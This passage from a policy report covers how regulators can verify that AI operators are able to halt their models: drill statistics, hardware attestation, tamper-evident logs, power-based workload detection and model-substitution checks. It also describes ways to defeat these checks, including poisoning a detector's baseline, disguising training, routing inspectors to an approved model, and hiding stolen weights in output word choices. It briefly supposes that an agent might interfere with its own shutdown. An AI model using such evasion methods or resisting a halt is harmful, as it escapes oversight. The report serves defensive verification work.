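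Paragraph 12 would let the Department of War act as custodian of the copies on its isolated networks, without a remote switch or a permit from the developer. A bank could choose either expiry or continuous supervision, though most would probably find expiry cheaper.

These paragraphs cannot bring back weights that developers published before the law took effect. The mine protocol let states defer the new standards for existing mines by up to nine years, which gave them time to modify or replace their stocks. Nobody can modify or replace every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded, so for those models the law would have to rely on hosting limits and public warnings.

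## Checking that the duty is met

A regulator cannot tell from outside whether an operator can halt its model within an hour or only claims it can. The regulator sees the inventory, the stop command and the servers only if the operator lets it. It should therefore look for evidence that would be different if the claim were false.

### From paperwork to inspection

The evidence in this table runs roughly from weak to strong.

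| Evidence | What it shows | What a firm could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | The firm has considered who stops the model and how | Nobody follows the policy, or it describes equipment that nobody has built |
| Records | What people and machines logged at the time | Events that nobody logged, and entries that someone changed later |
| Interviews | Whether the staff on duty know what to do | Anything the staff don't know or are afraid to mention |
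| Announced drill | The halt can work on a day the firm has prepared for | Faults that staff repaired the week before, and copies outside the drill |
| Unannounced drill | The halt works with ordinary staff on an ordinary day | Copies outside the drill |
| Technical proof | Which software a particular machine is running | Machines that the firm never presented |
| Inspection on site | Which equipment is in the building, and whether it matches the list | Other buildings, and anything that left before the inspectors arrived |

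Carelessness is probably more common than fraud, and inspectors can find much of it with the methods that take little effort. If an inspector had asked OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 which alerts would make them halt a test, they might have found the weakness that mattered in July.

Fraud is harder to find, because a firm with an undeclared copy of the AI can still pass a drill on all the declared ones. The regulator needs at least one measurement that doesn't depend on the firm's own list of copies, such as the computing time or electricity a site uses.

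*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits of AI companies into four assurance levels. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a single system. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best current practice, for all leading developers, and level 2, with more access to internal information, as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. A statute that required auditors to rule out significant deception would therefore require an audit that nobody can yet perform.

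### What drills can prove

The 299 flawless tests in the example clause are one case of a general rule. For an operator to show a reliability *R* with confidence *C*, the probability *Rⁿ* of passing *n* independent tests in a row must be no more than 1 − *C*, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

| Reliability to show | Flawless tests at 95% confidence | Flawless tests at 99% confidence |
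|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

An operator that halted its whole service once a week would need almost six years to complete 299 drills. By then it would have replaced the model, the servers and probably most of the staff, so the early drills would be poor evidence about the current system.

The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, and real shutdowns are not. Suppose an operator runs 300 tests in ten batches of 30, each on a single afternoon with the same staff and software. Statisticians often divide the size of such a sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of tests in a batch and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same batch. If *ρ* is 0.2, the 300 tests are equivalent to about 44 independent ones. If there are no failures, they show a reliability of about 93 percent instead of 99.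 An assessor cannot estimate *ρ* from a series without failures and has to judge it from the design.

Emergencies also differ from drills in ways that running more drills will not correct. The on-call engineer may be asleep, the login service may have failed along with other systems, or the agent may interfere. Some drills should recreate these conditions, for instance by barring staff from the usual login service.

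Testing the parts separately solves much of the numerical problem. Suppose a halt has four steps: the system accepts the command, the command reaches every server, the servers stop, and the agent's credentials stop working. If the steps have reliabilities *R*₁ to *R*₄ and fail independently, the probability that all four pass *n* tests each is

$$(R_1R_2R_3R_4)^n$$

If each step passes 299 tests without a failure, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the complete halt works at least 99 percent of the time. The operator can run these tests without interrupting the service by sending every server a harmless command that needs the same permission as a halt, halting servers one at a time, and revoking spare credentials. It still needs a few full drills to find faults that appear only when the parts work together, such as a command system that fails when 10,000 servers reply at once.

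As with the self-destructing mines, adding a second, independent mechanism further reduces the number of tests needed. If each mechanism passes 36 tests without a failure, the operator can show with 95 percent overall confidence that both fail together at most 1 percent of the time.

Unannounced drills address a different problem, which is that a halt may work only some of the time. Suppose a configuration error disables the halt for 36 days of the year. Two drills on independently chosen random days have a 19 percent chance of finding the error, and 12 have a 71 percent chance. If the 36 days are consecutive, holding the 12 drills on a random day of each month raises their chance to at least 82 percent, because the lapse must cover a large part of some month. However, after the June drill, staff would know that there would not be another until July. A regulator can address this by adding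 a few drills on dates chosen at random from the whole year.

Monthly drills should halt only one region or group of servers, because a full shutdown every month would harm users. Even in an unannounced full drill, one senior person can know the date in confidence and hospitals can switch to their fallback beforehand, as long as the staff who must carry out the halt get no warning.

### Attestation, step by step

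Attestation can give a regulator evidence about a machine without a visit. The expiring permits described earlier depend on it.

1. The inspector sends the machine a random number that nobody has used before.
2. As the machine starts, protected hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The measured software computes a hash of the model weights when it loads them.
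4. The hardware signs the measurement, the hash of the weights and the random number with a secret key that cannot leave it.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the hardware manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents the firm from reusing an old reply, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains.
6. The inspector compares the hashes with those of the approved software and model.

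The last step is useful only if somebody has examined the approved software. A valid attestation would show that the machine loaded a program called "shutdown-enabled server", even if its shutdown function had never worked. Attestation also requires trusting the manufacturer, and it provides no information about machines the firm leaves switched off or keeps elsewhere.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes attacks in which someone installs a device inside a machine to extract secrets from its protected hardware. This is another reason to trust attestation less when the machine is on a customer's premises.

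The slowdown from confidential computing has become fairly small. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8 percent loss in throughput on Nvidia's H100 chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of about 1 to 3 percent for inference on the newer B200, and 10 to 13 percent for training on eight chips. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this business and did not measure the time that attestation itself takes, but they compared the same machines with the protection on and off. The slowdown is small enough that a regulator could reasonably require attestation for new hosted deployments, with some time for firms to fix their configurations.

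Attestation can also tie a test result to a particular model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests inside protected hardware, which then signed a statement linking the hashes of the model, the tests and the result. They designed the system to record these statements in a public log, so a user could later check that the model answering a question was the one that had passed.

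Their prototype cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. Most of the difference came from running it on general-purpose processors. They expect a version on suitable graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected inference, which would be affordable for an annual test but expensive if used for every request.

### Logs that reveal changes

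A firm that controls its own records can rewrite them after an accident. A hash chain makes this detectable. The logging software computes a hash for each record *rᵢ* from the record and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Changing one old record changes every later hash. If the firm sends the latest hash to the regulator every hour, an inspector who recomputes the chain will detect any change to records more than an hour old. The regulator receives only a short string, so the firm's customers lose no privacy.

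The chain protects records only from the moment the software writes them. It cannot reveal a tool call that nobody logged, or an entry that was false from the start. Inspectors have to look for these by comparing the log with records that the firm doesn't control. If an agent made 600 purchases, the suppliers and the bank should have records of the same 600.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose logging that the firm does not control. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would hash all the traffic and send the hashes to the inspector, while the firm would store the traffic. The inspector could later pick hashes at random, and the firm would have to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check.

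If the firm has misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 randomly chosen records gives a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false one. The sample doesn't need to grow with traffic, so the method suits large services. But nobody has yet built the device, and the plan depends on guards or inspectors ruling out every other connection, including radio signals.

### Comparing computing use with declared work

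*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check it, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden project.

A site with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the operator can account for 6.8 million, the missing 400,000 could keep 555 chips running all month. An inspector looking for a very large training run might accept that gap.

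Accounting for chip-hours is much better at ruling out big projects than at finding one undeclared copy of a model. The 1-terabyte model in the earlier example needs 13 H100 chips, or 9,360 chip-hours a month, which is 0.13 percent of the total. Ordinary faults and idle time could easily hide that much use.

Measuring the current a GPU draws offers a way to check its workload without relying on the operator's register. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to the permitted work, answering requests and idling, so that it would flag anything that looked different. On a test day, it detected all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

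At that rate, a site with 10,000 monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would have to monitor a sample of chips or respond only to long or repeated alarms. The experiment also used one small model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

The detector's main weakness is the recording of permitted work that it learns from. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm for almost the entire idle period, so an inspector would have noticed. But when he added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, it missed all of one kind of hidden training and raised no alarms on permitted work. Testing the detector on undisguised training did not reveal the problem. Inspectors should therefore control the machine while they make the recording.

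A meter on a whole site is easier to install than thousands of sensors. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for power use that rises and falls about once a second as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulations, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

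The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. In small-scale training, the disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. These figures are encouraging, but nobody has yet confirmed them in a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm would set off the alarm.

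Both power methods have a more basic limitation for a duty of control, because they distinguish training from inference, and an undeclared copy that answers requests looks like a declared one. A site meter would also be unlikely to detect the ten-hour job on one chip that could remove a small model's safeguards. Sensors on individual chips might be more useful for confirming a shutdown, when idling is the only activity permitted, though Kimpson did not test that.

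### Is this the declared model?

After a recall, a regulator needs to know that the faulty version is out of service. The model name on a provider's website is weak evidence of which version is running. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published weights. Some of those firms may have compressed the model to save money, but their customers had no easy way to tell.

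Comparing answers is a poor defence against a firm that sets out to cheat, because the firm could send questions that look like an inspector's to the approved model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method available to users reliably catches a determined cheat in all circumstances. Inspectors should at least ask their questions through ordinary customer accounts.

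Inspectors can check a model's outputs much more reliably if they can run the approved weights themselves. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights and seed, an inspector can work out which token the model should have chosen at each point. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The rest differed because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and workload.

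A substituted or altered model produces more and larger mismatches. The method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes took up to a few thousand tokens to detect. For the largest model tested, which had 30 billion weights, a basic version of the method sometimes missed the smallest changes when the original was allowed to run on different kinds of hardware. The firm needs no extra computation to generate its answers. Checking the answers also takes the inspector less computation than producing them, because the model can process a finished reply all at once.

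For a closed model, the inspector can run the check on an isolated computer inside the firm's building, so the weights never leave. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, would make even this on-site access unnecessary. But Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove each token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, proving a 500-token reply would take about 15 days.

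### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

A firm can let inspectors watch it erase a disk, but that doesn't show whether someone had already copied it. Copying leaves the original unchanged, and inspectors can search only the places they know about. Attestation has the same limit, since it can show what one machine has erased but not what exists on other machines. A firm therefore can't know whether a certificate stating that no copies remain is true.

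The firm can still provide useful evidence:

- *Destruction of the listed copies.* Inspectors witness it, or protected hardware signs a statement that it has erased the key to an encrypted copy.
- *An unbroken history.* The logs match every read of the weights to an approved request, and every new copy to an entry in the inventory, from the end of training to the deletion.
- *A limit on what could have leaked.* Traffic records put a ceiling on how much of the file could have left by a known route.
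- *Statements from staff.* Those with access declare under penalty that they kept nothing, and the law protects anyone who reports a hidden copy.

A thief in control of a model's servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies by slightly changing the choice of words. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose limiting this leakage by logging every reply with its random seed and re-running a random sample on an isolated server. On a 30-billion-weight model, this left a thief less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to hide data in. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about that much data a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

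If the service had run for only 60 days, less than 30 percent of the file could have left in this way. But a thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could take all of them in about 50 days. The limit also weakens as the service grows. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 processors working at full capacity could leak 1 terabyte through the same loophole in under three days. A firm running one of the largest services therefore cannot rule out a leak on this evidence alone.

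A regulator may not want immediate deletion. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a firm that receives an emergency order must preserve the weights, which investigators may need to reproduce the fault. The regulator could have the firm encrypt one copy, store it under seal, and split the key between the firm and an independent custodian until the investigation ends.

### What nuclear inspectors add

Nuclear safeguards deal with a similar problem of custody. Under agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), states keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts by counting, weighing and measuring the material. Because inspectors cannot be in every storeroom all the time, they put tamper-evident seals on containers and install cameras that record movements between visits.

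Inspectors call the result continuity of knowledge. They don't need to measure the contents again if the seal is intact and the camera shows nothing unusual, but they may have to if the seal is broken or the camera has failed.

An AI regulator could put seals on the cabinets that hold the weights, the devices that store encryption keys and the traffic limiters. Cameras could show whether anyone took a drive out of the building. These cheap measures would help protect against insiders who tamper with or remove hardware, and would make attestation harder to defeat. Seals and cameras, like yearly counts of exported arms, work best when each object has its own serial number.

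A gap in the monitoring record is a bigger problem for AI than for uranium. If a camera fails, inspectors can weigh the uranium afterward to find out whether any is missing. If the log of access to a model's weights has a gap of an hour, inspectors cannot tell from the file whether someone copied it during that time. An AI regulator should therefore record each gap as a permanent uncertainty and ask how much data could have left during it.

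### States and firms

A regulator that audits a firm in its own country has the legal power to demand documents, question staff under oath, protect whistleblowers and fine the firm for lying. It can also keep trade secrets confidential under rules that a court will enforce.

States checking each other have none of these advantages. The inspected state may help deceive the inspectors, and it may suspect them of spying. Neither side will readily trust a chip or measuring device that the other made. This explains much of the research on power sensors and cable taps, which need little cooperation from the operator. Cankaya and colleagues, for example, designed their device so both sides can check what it sends without relying on a processor that both must trust.

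*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification. In one sketch, inspectors make sure the connections of every AI chip or server have tamper-evident taps that record random samples of the data passing through. Inspectors could then have part of the work rerun to see whether it matches what the operator declared. Taps on individual chips would be very hard to install, while taps further from the chips reveal less.

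A national regulator doesn't need this equipment for most hosted models, since surprise visits and penalties for false statements will usually be cheaper. It may want the equipment where the firm has the most to gain from lying, or where other countries also want reassurance.

### The audit clause and evaluators inside laboratories

H.R. 9917, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to verify compliance through "audit, telemetry, on-site inspection, or other forensic review," but only after a firm confirms that it has carried out an emergency order. The bill doesn't require anyone to test the shutdown before an emergency.

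The Secretary could still look earlier, because the bill provides powers to investigate, subpoena documents and take testimony under oath. A firm that fails to maintain the required capability could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. But an official would first need a reason to suspect a problem, and without drills might not have one until the switch failed. Non-public information that firms submit would also be exempt from freedom of information requests. This is sensible for details an attacker could use, but the department should have to publish whether each firm passed.

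Proposals for continuous access have moved faster than the bill. Perez recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), companies committed to giving these evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, which tests AI models for safety, wants the evaluators to check developers' specific claims and report publicly.

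The main argument for placing evaluators inside the company is timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. An outsider testing a finished model also cannot see whether the company's monitors cover all its uses. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in the idea, but the July incident supports its argument.

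Evaluators who work inside a company for years may come to depend on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. They also recommend finding ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies they audit. A company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it when the findings become embarrassing. Perez would give both authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right of access to evidence.

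*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The House version of the bill lacks this requirement, which will lapse unless both chambers agree by January 5, 2027. Testing how dangerous a model is would not establish whether its operator can stop it.

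Three more paragraphs would give the example clause an inspection power of its own:

> 16. The regulator may inspect without notice any site where an operator runs a covered model, and may order unannounced drills. It must postpone a drill that would endanger life.
> 17. An operator must send the regulator a hash of its inventory, access and shutdown records every hour, and keep the records for at least a year.
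> 18. An operator that reports a deletion must state which copies it destroyed and how, where it searched for others, and any period for which its records are incomplete.

### An inspection plan for a hosted model

This plan is for a service that runs on 3,000 servers at three sites. After three months of automated tests, five inspectors could probably do the on-site work in a week. The figures are illustrative.

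| Step | What the inspectors do | Standard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before | Choose 299 servers and times at random for automated halts; test the command and credential steps separately | No failures; after a repair, the count starts again |
| Day 1, without notice | Arrive at one site, take a hash of the inventory, and check seals and camera records | No unexplained opening or gap |
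| Day 1 | Pick 59 machines on the floor and look for them in the inventory, then pick 59 from the inventory and find them | All match, which shows with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of each group is correct |
| Day 2 | Request fresh attestations from all 3,000 servers | Every server is running approved software and weights |
| Day 2 | Interview night-shift staff without their managers | Each can name who may order a halt and show how to start one |
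| Day 3 | Compare 3,200 random log entries with the hourly hashes, and a sample of tool calls with outside records | No altered or missing entries |
| Day 3 | Compare a month's chip-hours with declared work | The operator explains any difference above 1 percent |
| Day 4 | Collect 5,000 tokens of replies through ordinary customer accounts and check them on an isolated server | The replies match the declared version |
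| Random day within the next two months | Order a full drill, with hospitals already on their fallback | Inference stops within 60 minutes; staff deal with pending actions within four hours; nothing restarts by itself |
| Same two months | Plant 20 harmless events for the monitors to find | The monitors find all 20, which shows a detection rate of at least 86 percent |
| Ten working days after the last test | Send the operator a full report and publish a summary | The result expires after a year, or sooner if the operator changes the shutdown system |
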